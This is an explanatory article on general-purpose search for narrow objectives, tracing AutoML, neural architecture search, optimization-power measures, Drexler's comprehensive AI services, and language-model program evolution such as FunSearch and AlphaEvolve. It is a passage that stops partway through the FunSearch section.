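# General-purpose search on narrow objectives, from AutoML to program evolution with language models

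## What is general and what is narrow in these systems?

General-purpose search on narrow objectives is a way of building AI systems that applies one reusable search procedure to one precisely defined goal at a time. The procedure proposes a candidate solution, scores it, decides whether to keep it, and starts again from what it kept. Depending on the goal, the candidate may be a list of coordinates, a scheduling rule, a computer program or the layout of a neural network. A prominent recent example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which large language models (LLMs, the text-generating models behind chatbots) rewrite programs and an automatic test scores each rewrite. It grew out of FunSearch, a smaller system of the same kind. Related, older tools in automated machine learning (AutoML) choose the models, settings and network structures for a learning task.

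These systems fit badly on the usual scale from narrow to general AI. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, a standard example of narrow AI, which beats humans at chess but cannot apply its abilities to unrelated problems. When a user sets AlphaEvolve to pack shapes into a square, it also produces only packings, but the same code can work on circuit design or data-centre scheduling. Whether AlphaEvolve counts as narrow therefore depends on which part of the system the word describes.

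### The loop and its parts

Every system in this family repeats the same steps. A *proposer* generates a candidate using random mutation, a trained controller or an LLM. An *evaluator*, which is a piece of code or a test, scores the candidate. A selection rule then decides which candidates survive, and the proposer builds its next candidates from the survivors. Together, the proposer, evaluator and selection rule form the *search engine*. The *search space* is the set of all candidates the system can express.

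The *objective* is what the user wants from a run. The evaluator is only a proxy for it, so a candidate can score well without meeting the objective at all.

The core of *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) fits into six lines of pseudocode: draw earlier programs from a database, build a prompt from them, get an edit from an LLM, apply the edit, run the evaluator, and store the result. The user settles the "What?" by writing the evaluator and supplying a starting program, which can be crude as long as it runs, and the system works out the "How?".

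A toy engine illustrates this reuse. Each candidate is a list of thirty numbers between 0 and 1. The proposer copies the best list so far and slightly raises or lowers one number chosen at random. The selection rule keeps the new list only if it scores at least as high as the previous best. The user supplies a starting list, which can have a low score.

Suppose the first task is to pack ten circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The evaluator reads the thirty numbers in groups of three, as the horizontal position, vertical position and radius of each circle. The score is 0 if two circles overlap or one crosses the edge of the square, and otherwise it is the sum of the radii. If a nudge raises one radius from 0.10 to 0.12 and the bigger circle still fits, the score rises by 0.02 and the engine keeps the new list. If the bigger circle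 overlaps another, the score falls to 0 and the engine goes back to the old list.

The second task is to shorten the round trip of a delivery van with thirty stops. The evaluator now gives each stop one of the thirty numbers, sorts the stops from smallest to largest number, and adds up the distance the van drives in that order. The score is minus that distance, so shorter trips score higher. For example, suppose stops A, B, C and D are at the corners of a square with 1 km sides, in order around the square, and have the numbers 0.20, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.90. The van goes A, C, B, D and home, crossing the square diagonally twice and driving about 4.83 km. Changing B's number from 0.45 to 0.35 changes the order to A, B, C, D and shortens the trip to 4 km.

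The user rewrote only the evaluator between the two tasks. The proposer and the selection rule contain no information about circles or roads.

The toy engine also performs rather poorly, because it eventually reaches a packing that no single nudge improves, even though a quite different arrangement would score higher. Engines in practical use differ from it mainly in how they generate proposals and how they escape such dead ends, usually by keeping many candidates at once.

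### Five features, each broad or narrow

Five features describe any system of this kind. A system can be broad in one of them and narrow in the next.

| Feature | What it covers | A narrow case | A broad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | The range of tasks the loop accepts | A program that searches only chess moves | The toy engine; AlphaEvolve |
| Proposer's knowledge | The information that shapes the proposals | Random nudges | An LLM trained on text from every field |
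| Proposer's reach | What the proposer and its candidates can read, change or contact during a run | Thirty numbers in one program's memory | Open internet access and a budget |
| Objective | What the user wants from the run | The largest sum of radii | As much money as possible, with no end date |
| Product | What the run leaves behind | Coordinates of ten circles | A component of a general-purpose AI model |

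The toy engine shows that a broad engine needs no knowledge. The evaluator limits its breadth, and AlphaEvolve's. Novikov and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve cannot take on tasks that require manual experiments, because no program can score the candidates. Within that limit, AlphaEvolve is general in a strong sense, since the same loop worked on problems in analysis, geometry and combinatorics and on the software that runs Google's data centres. DeepMind researchers had earlier built a more specialized system for one of AlphaEvolve's tasks, finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

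How much knowledge a system draws on is also separate from how much it can affect. An LLM that receives a prompt and returns an edit may use knowledge from across chemistry but affect nothing outside the text it returns. The evaluator then runs the candidate program, which can open files or network connections unless someone has blocked access to them. A script that randomly changes prices in a live online shop and keeps whatever raises sales uses almost no knowledge, but it affects every customer.

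How broad the objective is depends almost entirely on the evaluator the user writes. One of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems had a very narrow goal, to increase the sum of radii in a circle packing, and the best known value rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358. Yet the toy engine would accept an evaluator that returns a company's bank balance after a year, with no change to the engine's code. No engineering barrier separates the two uses, which differ only in the evaluator and in how much access the user grants.

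A search with a narrow objective can still produce something with general uses, which is easy to overlook. A packing run may produce only a handful of coordinates, but if an AlphaEvolve evaluator trains and scores a machine-learning model, the run produces a recipe for making models. One of AlphaEvolve's engineering tasks had the narrow objective of speeding up a matrix-multiplication routine. The result sped up the training of the LLM that AlphaEvolve itself runs on, which people also use for a wide range of other tasks.

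### How hard a run selects

None of the five features measures how strongly a run selects. For that, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a count in bits. Rank every candidate in the search space by score and find the share *p* that scores at least as high as the winner. The measure is then

bits = log₂(1/*p*).

A winner from the top half of the space has 1 bit of *optimization pressure*, one from the top quarter has 2, and one from the top 1/1,024 has 10. Picking the best of 1,024 random candidates therefore applies about 10 bits, since the best of that many independent draws lands on average in the top 1/1,025. Yudkowsky calls this quantity optimization power. Some writers use "pressure" for the effort a search spends, but from here on it always means this count of bits.

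Each extra bit on this scale doubles the number of random draws needed, so twenty bits take about a million draws and forty take about a trillion. Yudkowsky's example is shuffling a book's letters at random in the hope of producing a play as good as Shakespeare's, which a trillion shuffles would not come close to doing. Engines that build on survivors are meant to need fewer tries. A van with ten stops has 181,440 possible round trips, so if exactly one of them is shortest, finding it takes about 17.5 bits of selection. An engine that improves one route step by step can find it in far fewer than 181,440 tries, but the result still counts as about 17.5 bits.

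In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials and any other resource the search uses, and seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Another pointed out that a search space is often unbounded, and that the set of all programs, for instance, has no natural size to divide by. Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this in the post, writing that the count is relative to a chosen baseline of what happens without optimization, and that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems.

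When an LLM proposes the candidate programs, the measured selection pressure depends heavily on the baseline. A working sorting program is extremely rare among random strings of characters but quite common among a good LLM's answers. A run that ends with one has therefore applied enormous pressure relative to random strings but almost none relative to the LLM's unselected output, because the LLM already contained the knowledge needed to write it. The LLM's unselected output is the more useful baseline for measuring how much selection itself contributed.

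Whichever baseline one takes, the count does not measure how many kinds of task a system can do. A reader of the 2008 post gave the example of outputting ten million bits so that no two consecutive bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can achieve it. Yudkowsky replied that the problem would be hard for a searcher that tried strings blindly against a black-box test, and that it looks easy to people because they see the short program at once. That seems right as a defence of the measure, but the few lines of code still can do nothing else. Another comment described a machine that scores low but can do a great deal. Its only goal is that one coin should not land heads, so it can apply at most about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast energy installation in space to check that the coin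 is gone.

Yudkowsky told a commenter that he does not equate intelligence with bits in any single domain, and he reserved the word for "efficient cross-domain optimization". His post the next day, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, divides the bits by the resources a system used, or by the optimization that went into building it.

### Why anyone asked

The question of breadth became important with *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on the form advanced AI might take. It described a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. Much earlier writing had instead pictured a superintelligent system as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. Drexler called his alternative comprehensive AI services. In a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive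 AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), he said that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in artificial general intelligence (AGI).

The argument is that AI research and development consists of tasks people perform, and advances in AI automate such tasks, so they will come to automate AI research and development too. AI technology can therefore improve itself as a field without any single system that rewrites itself. Drexler's evidence that this had begun included automatic tuning of training settings, the discovery of new training algorithms by reinforcement learning (learning from trial and reward), and a 2017 system by Zoph and colleagues that also used reinforcement learning to discover neural network architectures. He added that people still had to define the search spaces and expected this to last for some time. All three examples rely on search engines in the sense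 used here.

Drexler's safety argument is that strong optimization for a bounded task tends to confine a system to that task. An efficient translation program will never plan a vehicle's path, because optimization removes abilities that use resources without helping with translation. This holds even if the program benefits from broad knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, since it still only turns one text into another. He also argues that optimizing an AI system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task.

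The claim holds only if the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and the score penalizes resource use and side effects. The circle-packing evaluator above meets the first condition but not the second, because it has no such penalties. This is harmless with a toy proposer that has no reach, but the missing penalties could matter with a capable proposer that has wide reach. Much of the later dispute over whether such systems count as narrow concerns this difference.

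Four years after the report, Drexler judged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his model still described AI development quite well, although LLMs were very unlike anything he had anticipated. In search systems, the unexpected feature is the proposer's knowledge.

- 2013: Thornton, Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown publish Auto-WEKA, which chooses a classification algorithm and its settings together.
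- 2014: Researchers hold a workshop on AutoML at the International Conference on Machine Learning.
- 2017: Zoph and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find neural network architectures, an early landmark of neural architecture search.
- 2019: Drexler's report cites that work as a step toward automated AI research.
- 2023: Romera-Paredes and colleagues present FunSearch. An LLM now writes the proposals, which are single functions of up to 10 or 20 lines.
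- May 2025: Novikov and colleagues present AlphaEvolve, whose LLMs edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any programming language.

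## How do AutoML and neural architecture search find designs?

In the systems that came before FunSearch, people drew up the options in advance and the search chose among them, with no language model to write candidates. When such a search returns a good design, it is not obvious how much of the quality comes from the search and how much from the person who drew up the options. Researchers spent several years measuring this.

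### One search over algorithms and settings

WEKA is an open-source collection of machine-learning methods. Its users have to pick a learning algorithm and then set its hyperparameters, the settings that a person fixes before training, such as how many data points a leaf of a decision tree must contain. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, a preprint whose conference version followed in 2013, merged the two choices into one. They named the task the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization problem, or CASH. In slightly simplified notation it reads

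(ĵ, λ̂) = argmin over j and λ ∈ Λⱼ of (1/k) Σᵢ L(Aⱼ(λ), Tᵢ, Vᵢ), with i running from 1 to k.

Aⱼ is the j-th algorithm on the list, Λⱼ is the set of hyperparameter settings it accepts, and λ is one of those settings. The tool scores each pair of algorithm and setting by k-fold cross-validation, which cuts the training data into k equal parts and runs k rounds. In round i it trains the algorithm on Tᵢ, which is everything except the i-th part, and tests it on Vᵢ, the i-th part. L is the share of Vᵢ that the trained model misclassifies. Dividing the sum by k gives the average error, and argmin returns the pair with the lowest average.

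Treating the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter turns the formula into a single search. The hyperparameters form a tree with that choice at the top, and each algorithm's own hyperparameters matter only if that algorithm is chosen. For example, the number of trees in a random forest is irrelevant if the search has picked a neural network. Auto-WEKA's search covered 39 classification algorithms and several ways of selecting input features, with 786 hyperparameters in total. Even with at most ten values for each, there are more than 10⁴⁷ combinations.

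Auto-WEKA's proposer used Bayesian optimization. After each trial, it fitted a statistical model to all the scores so far and used the model to predict the error of untried settings, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. It then chose the setting with the largest expected value of max(c_min − c, 0), where c_min is the lowest error found so far and c is the unknown error of the new setting. A setting can rank first because its predicted error is low or because the prediction is very uncertain. One of the two versions that Thornton and colleagues tried picked every second setting at random, in case the model was wrong.

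Auto-WEKA was tested on 21 datasets, with four parallel runs of 30 processor-hours each, against a random search over a grid of settings that used about 400 processor-hours per dataset. It beat the random search on 20 of the 21 in cross-validation error, which Auto-WEKA minimizes. On test data that no method had seen, it beat the competing methods on 15 datasets, tied on 3 and lost on 3. It cut the error by more than 15%, in relative terms, on 12 datasets in cross-validation but only 5 on the test data.

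Some shrinkage of this kind is expected, because a search that tries many settings on the same data will find some that suit those data by luck. Auto-WEKA had the lowest test error on all 11 of the largest datasets, where luck matters least. In early runs, Thornton and colleagues had seen the search choose settings that fit the training data very well but generalized poorly, so they withheld 30% of the training data until each search had finished.

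### A controller that learns to write networks

Neural architecture search (NAS) is a special case of hyperparameter optimization (Li and Talwalkar, 2019, *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*). It chooses how many layers a neural network has, what each layer computes, and which layers feed which. Researchers usually split a NAS method into a search space, a search strategy (the proposer and the selection rule), and a way of estimating performance (the evaluator). The evaluator uses most of the computation because the obvious way to score an architecture is to train it.

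*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) started the modern wave of architecture search. Its main test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The proposer, called the controller, was a small recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence by feeding each output back in as the next input. It generated an architecture as a string of choices. For each convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, it chose a filter height and width, each from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a filter count from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also chose which earlier layers fed into the new one.

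The system then built the network and trained it for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, on 45,000 images. It measured accuracy on another 5,000 images and turned the result into a reward, the cube of the best accuracy in the last five epochs. The controller's weights then moved along the gradient

∇J ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log P(aₜ | earlier choices) · (Rₖ − b).

Here m is the number of networks in the batch, aₜ is the t-th choice in writing network k, P is the probability the controller gave to that choice, Rₖ is the network's reward and b is a running average of earlier rewards. Suppose b is 0.80. A network with 94% accuracy gets a reward of 0.94³, about 0.83, so the update makes every choice that led to it more likely. A network with 92% accuracy gets about 0.78, so its choices become less likely. The controller receives no information about why a network did well.

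A hundred copies of the controller ran in parallel, each training eight networks at a time, which kept 800 graphics processors (GPUs) busy. Sources differ on how long the search took. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about a thousand papers, gives two weeks. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018), by Pham, Guan and colleagues, including Zoph and Le, gives 21 to 28 days. The total is therefore between 11,200 and 22,400 GPU-days.

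After the search had tried 12,800 networks, the best design had a test error of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design called DenseNet and 3.46% for a more refined DenseNet. People contributed a good deal to that result. The controller's best network had an error of 4.47%, which Zoph and Le reduced to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer. They had also decided to put pooling layers, which shrink the image, at positions 13 and 24. When they let the controller choose the strides (how far each filter moves at a step), which also shrink the image, the error was 6.01%, slightly worse than the 5.50% it reached when it could not choose them.

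They also ran the search on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and scored designs by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word (lower is better). Their result of 62.4 beat the previous best by 3.6. On this task, the controller's best designs were better than those from random search, both individually and on average.

### Evolution with a limited lifespan

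Reinforcement learning dominated early NAS, then lost ground to simpler strategies that needed less compute. A follow-up, *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), kept the controller but gave it a faster and more stable training rule. It also changed the search space so that the controller designed only two small modules, called cells, and people stacked copies of them into a full network. A search could therefore run on small networks and small images, and its cells could be reused for much larger ones.

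Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the same space without a controller. Each cell consists of five combinations, each of which applies an operation from a fixed list to each of two earlier results and adds the outcomes. The search keeps a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it draws 25 at random, copies the design of the most accurate one and makes one random change, either a new connection or a new operation. It trains the new network for 25 epochs, adds it to the population and removes the oldest member.

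The standard algorithm removes the worst network in the sample, so removing the oldest was new. Training is noisy, and an architecture can score well once by luck. Under the standard rule, a lucky network may stay for the whole experiment and fill the population with its descendants. When every network is soon removed because of its age, a design persists only if its copies repeatedly train well. Real and colleagues called this explanation speculative, but the aging version did better in an artificial search space they built where noise in the score was the only difficulty.

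"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search by running each five times on identical code. Each run evaluated 20,000 networks and took 450 GPUs about seven days. Evolution was ahead early on but ended with about the same accuracy as reinforcement learning, and both beat random search. The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, had a 3.34% error rate on CIFAR-10, against 3.41% reported for the best controller-designed network of similar size. A version enlarged to 469 million parameters and retrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, reached 83.9% accuracy, a record at the time. The paper describes evolution as "random search plus selection" and says plain random search might do as well if it ran for very long.

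### Sharing weights

Those searches trained thousands of networks from scratch, recorded one number for each and discarded the trained weights. ENAS, a system by Pham and colleagues, reuses the weights. Every architecture in its search space is a path through one large graph, and each operation at each position in the graph has a single set of weights. If two candidates use the same small convolution in the same place, the later one starts with the weights learned by the earlier one.

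ENAS alternates between two phases. It first trains the shared weights for one pass over the data, using whichever architectures the controller samples. It then freezes those weights and trains the controller for about 2,000 steps, computing each reward from the accuracy on a small batch of validation images. ENAS does not train any candidate separately until the end, when it samples several designs, keeps the best and trains it from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, over a thousand times less computing than the earlier controller systems used. Its network had a 2.89% error rate with CutOut, a training trick that blanks out patches of each image, compared with 2.65% for the earlier controller system.

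Li and Talwalkar later estimated that evaluating one CIFAR-10 architecture takes about 4 GPU-hours with full training, about 19 minutes with a scheme that stops poor candidates early, and about 0.8 minutes with shared weights.

*DARTS* (2018) removed the controller as well. At each point where the network could use one of several operations, it uses all of them at once and takes a weighted sum:

output(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), where pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(α), with the lower sum over all the operations.

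The α values are ordinary numbers, one per operation, so gradient descent can adjust the choice of architecture along with the network's weights w. The search looks for the α that minimizes the loss on validation data, where w minimizes the loss on training data for that α. Finding that w exactly would require full training at every step. DARTS instead approximates it with a single gradient step on w and alternates between updating w and α, as *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains. At the end, it keeps the operation with the largest α at each point. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents DARTS as the standard example of using gradients to search a space of around 10¹⁸ architectures.

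Weight sharing saves computation but makes the score less accurate. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and that no single architecture can reach its best performance with weights that must serve all the others. Training each design separately but briefly can also produce a misleading ranking. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and trained the four resulting designs from scratch, and the design that led after 100 epochs came last after 600.

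### The random-search challenge

Pham and colleagues tested whether ENAS found good architectures or merely searched a space full of them. They drew designs at random and trained them with the same settings. On CIFAR-10 without CutOut, the random cells had an error rate of 6.77%, against 3.54% for the cells that ENAS found. The team concluded that training the controller properly was crucial.

One random draw per search space is very little evidence. Li and Talwalkar tested two versions of random search, with a budget similar to that of DARTS. The first trained over 700 random architectures for one epoch each, then repeatedly kept the best quarter and gave them four times as much training. The second used shared weights but had no controller and no α. It trained one randomly chosen path through the graph on each batch of data, then used the shared weights to score thousands of random architectures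 and fully trained the best one. Their figures for CIFAR-10, all with CutOut, were as follows.

| Method | Proposer | Search cost (GPU-days) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet-B, a sibling of AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.55 ± 0.05 |
| NASNet-A | Trained controller | 2,000 | 2.65 |
| ENAS | Trained controller, shared weights | 0.5 for one trial | 2.89 (best) |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | Gradient descent, shared weights | 10 | 2.78 ± 0.12 |
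| Random search from the DARTS paper, 24 designs | Random, full training | 4 | 3.29 ± 0.15 |
| Random search with early stopping | Random | 9 | 3.03 ± 0.13 |
| Random search with shared weights | Random | 9.7 | 2.85 ± 0.08 |

DARTS still leads here, but by much less than the random baseline in the DARTS paper suggested. On Penn Treebank, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, against the published 55.7 for DARTS, but a repeat with new random seeds gave 56.5. Differences of that size between runs are larger than most of the claimed advances. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 NAS papers from leading conferences since 2018 and found that none was exactly reproducible, because each lacked some combination of code, random seeds and tuning records.

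Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used an even weaker baseline, the average accuracy of random architectures with no selection among them. For each of eight NAS methods on five image datasets, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same space, and trained all sixteen the same way. They reported the relative improvement, 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r, where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and Acc_r that of the random ones. If the search contributes nothing, the value is zero.

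Yang and colleagues compared searched architectures with randomly sampled ones across 40 combinations of method and dataset. The average improvement over random sampling ranged from −3.44% to +2.87%. The searched architectures were worse on average in 13 combinations, and only PDARTS beat random sampling on all five datasets. ENAS improved on random sampling by 0.01% on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the wide gap that Pham and colleagues had reported. The comparison by Yang and colleagues deserves more weight because it averages eight draws and holds the training recipe fixed.

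They then trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS search space. The architectures' mean accuracy was 97.03%, with a range from 96.18% to 97.56%. Retraining the same architecture with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately poor one shifted the distribution by only 0.18 points. In contrast, going from the plainest training recipe to one with all the training tricks raised accuracy by more than 3 points. With the full recipe, the best of eight random architectures reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the state of the art.

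Picking the best of 214 random candidates applies a little under 8 bits of optimization pressure. In this space, the best candidate scored about half a percentage point above the average, and some of that gap will come from chance differences between random seeds. Changing the training recipe gained six times as much. Most of the knowledge that made these networks good was in place before any search began, in the cell-based structure, the number of cells (which a person picks) and the training method. These results don't justify the same conclusion for all of NAS, because the random-search comparisons by Zoph and Le and by Real and colleagues favoured the trained or evolved designs. Both searches, however, trained thousands of networks separately, each for at least 25 epochs, which took far more compute than the methods that Yang and colleagues tested.

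The critics also proposed remedies. Li and Talwalkar wanted each new method to report how many times more computing random search would need to match it, to show which of its components mattered, and to give results over several independent runs. They also asked for benchmarks that need less computing. One of these, NAS-Bench-201, provides scores for every architecture in a small search space, all trained in advance, so researchers can look up a score instead of computing it, and everyone searches the same space. In a comparison on this benchmark that *LM-Searcher* (2025) reports, DARTS ends up with a network that gets 54.30% on the CIFAR-10 test, while other methods get 93% to 94%. In its own search space, DARTS reaches about 97%. The two set-ups train networks differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, if a method does well where nearly every network scores 97% and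 badly where scores vary more, it probably owes much of its success to the search space.

### Starting from elementary operations

One way to reduce any human knowledge built into the options a search can choose from is to make those options as basic as possible. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) starts from empty programs and uses only basic mathematical operations. Its evolutionary search changes the programs at random and periodically keeps those that do best on the given learning tasks.

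The search space is enormous, and almost no program in it works. The simplest useful learner needs three lines. The first multiplies inputs x by stored weights w to get a prediction s, the second compares s with the correct answer y, and the third adds a small multiple of (y − s) · x to w. The third line is gradient descent for a linear model. An empty program has none of these lines, and any two of them are of little use without the other.

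The search still evolved neural networks that train by gradient descent when it ran on data labelled by a randomly weighted "teacher" network. The researchers then moved to two-class image problems from CIFAR-10 and a larger set of operations, to reduce any bias toward known algorithms, and reported finding reasonable algorithms there too.

In another experiment, the population began with an existing algorithm, which evolution adapted to the task. Something like dropout, the practice of randomly disturbing a network during training so that it does not memorize, appeared when the task needed regularization. Learning-rate decay, which shrinks the training steps over time, appeared when the task needed fast learning. These two rediscoveries started from a human-designed algorithm, unlike the networks that evolved from empty programs. People already used all of these techniques, so the results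 show that a search can reach real machine-learning ideas from very little, but not that it can find better ones.

### Lion, a search result that people use elsewhere

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) applied program search to one component of training, the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. The product, Lion, is short enough to write out. Let g be the current gradient, m a running average of past gradients (the momentum), η the step size and λ a small factor that pulls weights toward zero. Each step does the following:

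c = β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

w ← w − η · (sign(c) + λ · w)

m ← β₂ · m + (1 − β₂) · g

The sign function returns +1 or −1 and discards the magnitude. Apart from the pull toward zero, every weight therefore moves by the same amount, whether its blended gradient c is 0.003 or 40. Adam, the usual choice, also keeps a running average of squared gradients for each weight to scale the steps. Lion doesn't store this average, so it uses less memory.

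According to the 2023 paper, Lion cut the computing needed to train diffusion models, a type of image generator, by up to 2.3 times, and matched or beat Adam on language models. Its advantage grows with training batch size, but in some settings the gains were small or not statistically significant. Google uses Lion in its model for predicting clicks on search ads. In the earlier table's terms, Lion is a broad product of a narrow objective, since an optimizer can train any network.

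*Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that Lion's abrupt sign function can prevent some models from converging, and describes RLion, a variant that uses a smoother function. A separate evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based updates, which it combined with Adam-style scaling. The paper treats this as independent confirmation, but Lion had been public for more than two years, so the degree of independence depends on which operations the researchers made available to the search. The search also scored its candidates on training runs of only 500 steps.

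### Have language models replaced classical NAS?

An LLM can propose architectures directly, because its training data describes thousands of them. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that LLMs work best alongside the older methods. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that current LLMs struggle to produce complex architectures that run, and that their proposals cluster around patterns from their training data. In the paper's system, a conventional algorithm makes the coarse plan and steers toward variety, and the LLM fills in the details so that the network runs. The paper reports gains over existing NAS methods of 0.69 points on CIFAR-10, 1.83 on CIFAR-100 and 2.68 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

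*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) compared the two approaches on six tasks, using three LLMs and a fixed total budget. In one, an LLM kept proposing whole architectures based on past results. In the other, the system switched partway to classical search, which recombined modules across the slots of an architecture template. Switching gave better results for several pairs of task and model, because classical search kept finding better architectures after the LLM's proposals had levelled off. The gain was statistically significant on three tasks.

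The choice of algorithm hardly mattered inside the slotted space, where regularized evolution, the method of Real and colleagues, and plain random search each won on three of the six tasks. Changing the search space made a great deal of difference. Random search got errors of 0.46%, 11.28% and 33.51% on three tasks with 160 evaluations in the slotted space, but 12.99%, 69.10% and 38.54% with 1,000 evaluations in einspace, which is much less restricted.

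This repeats the finding of Li and Talwalkar and of Yang and colleagues, except that the LLM now helps to define the search space. The quality of that space depends on the model. With Qwen3.6, the planning step produced defective alternatives for some slots, and classical search then did worse than the LLM's own proposals on five of the six tasks.

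## How does program evolution with a language model work?

Program evolution with a language model keeps the evolutionary loop of older systems but uses a language model trained on code to propose programs. AutoML-Zero, which evolved learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, changed its programs at random, and almost no program in its search space worked. A language model makes much better proposals because it was trained on examples of how people write and revise programs.

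### The language model as a mutation operator

In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) set out to remove two long-standing problems in genetic programming, the field that evolves computer programs. First, researchers had to decide in advance which functions, variables and control structures evolution could use, which limited what it could find. Second, the changes were random, and even a small random change to code often completely alters what the program does, whereas a small random change to a neural network's weights usually alters its behaviour only a little.

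The ELM method uses a diff model. A diff records one change to a file, and programmers store it with a commit message, a short note on what the change does. The model is trained on diffs from the code-sharing site GitHub to predict the diff from the file and the message. To mutate a program, ELM gives the model the program and an invented commit message. In the main experiment, the message described a changed function 40% of the time, changed parameters 30% of the time and a small change the remaining 30%.

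Lehman and colleagues compared this operator with random mutation on 4-Parity, a function that adds four input bits and returns the remainder after division by two. They planted up to five bugs in it (four misnamed variables and a division by three instead of two) and counted how often a single mutation fixed them all. Random mutation's success rate fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. A diff model with only 300 million parameters did fix all five in one step. However, parity is a textbook function, so the model may have learned it from its GitHub training data.

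The main experiment is better evidence, because it used a domain that the model had not seen in training. The domain was Sodarace, a simulation in which two-dimensional robots walk across terrain. Each candidate was a Python program that lists a robot's parts. Starting from a mediocre hand-written example, ELM produced hundreds of thousands of programs whose robots could walk. It selected programs with MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into categories and keeps the best in each. Here the categories were ranges of height, width and mass, and the best robot was the one that travelled farthest. A tall, slow walker stays in the collection even if a low, fast one travels farther, and its descendants may be better than either. Lehman and colleagues then trained a new model on these programs, so that it could produce a suitable walker for a given terrain.

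They also found that a diff model was unnecessary, since general code models given the right prompt, or an instruction to edit the code, did better on 4-Parity. *Language Model Crossover* (2023) put several parent programs into one prompt, so that the model's continuation mixed features of all of them, much as biological crossover mixes the genes of two parents. In tests on the same robots, with one to three parents per prompt and three model sizes, more parents generally helped.

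### Why search for programs rather than objects?

Mathematicians usually want an object, such as a packing or a set of points, and the program that builds it is only a means. Searching over programs can still be better than searching over objects directly, even though one LLM call takes far more compute than a direct change to the object. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a graph problem. The task is to join 50 points with as many edges as possible without creating a triangle or a cycle of four edges.

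A standard local search starts from a random graph and adds or removes one of the 1,225 possible edges at a time. It easily gets stuck at a messy graph that no single change improves. The best graph, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 edges and a very short description. It consists of five pentagons and five pentagrams, with each group numbered from 0 to 4 and the points of every figure numbered from 0 to 4 around its circle. Point *j* of pentagon *a* connects to point *a·b + j*, modulo 5, of pentagram *b*.

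That recipe fits into a few lines of code, whereas most of the messy graphs have no short recipe, so a search over short programs seldom gets stuck in them. Several natural programs also build the same good graph, so the search can reach it in more than one way. Georgiev and colleagues estimate that program search can often succeed with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than local search. They suggest the preference for simple structure as a likely explanation but have not proved it.

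Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. They write that their system, FunSearch, in a loose sense looks for objects of low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning objects that a short program can produce. For example, a program of a few lines generates one of their constructions, a set of 237,984 vectors. People can also read a short program, and the team noticed that one evolved program treated certain coordinates alike. They used this symmetry to narrow the next search.

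The preference for short programs is a handicap when no short program can build the best object directly. Many good packings are irregular, so a program that builds one directly has to contain something close to a list of its coordinates. In these cases, AlphaEvolve evolves a different kind of program, described below under search mode.

### FunSearch: a skeleton with one missing function

One of the main problems FunSearch was applied to was the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors of length *n*, with entries 0, 1 or 2 and arithmetic modulo 3, in which no three vectors lie on a line. The task is to make the collection as large as possible. In two dimensions the vectors form a 3 × 3 grid, and the largest cap set has four of them. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to *n* = 6, and at *n* = 8 the search space has around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ elements.

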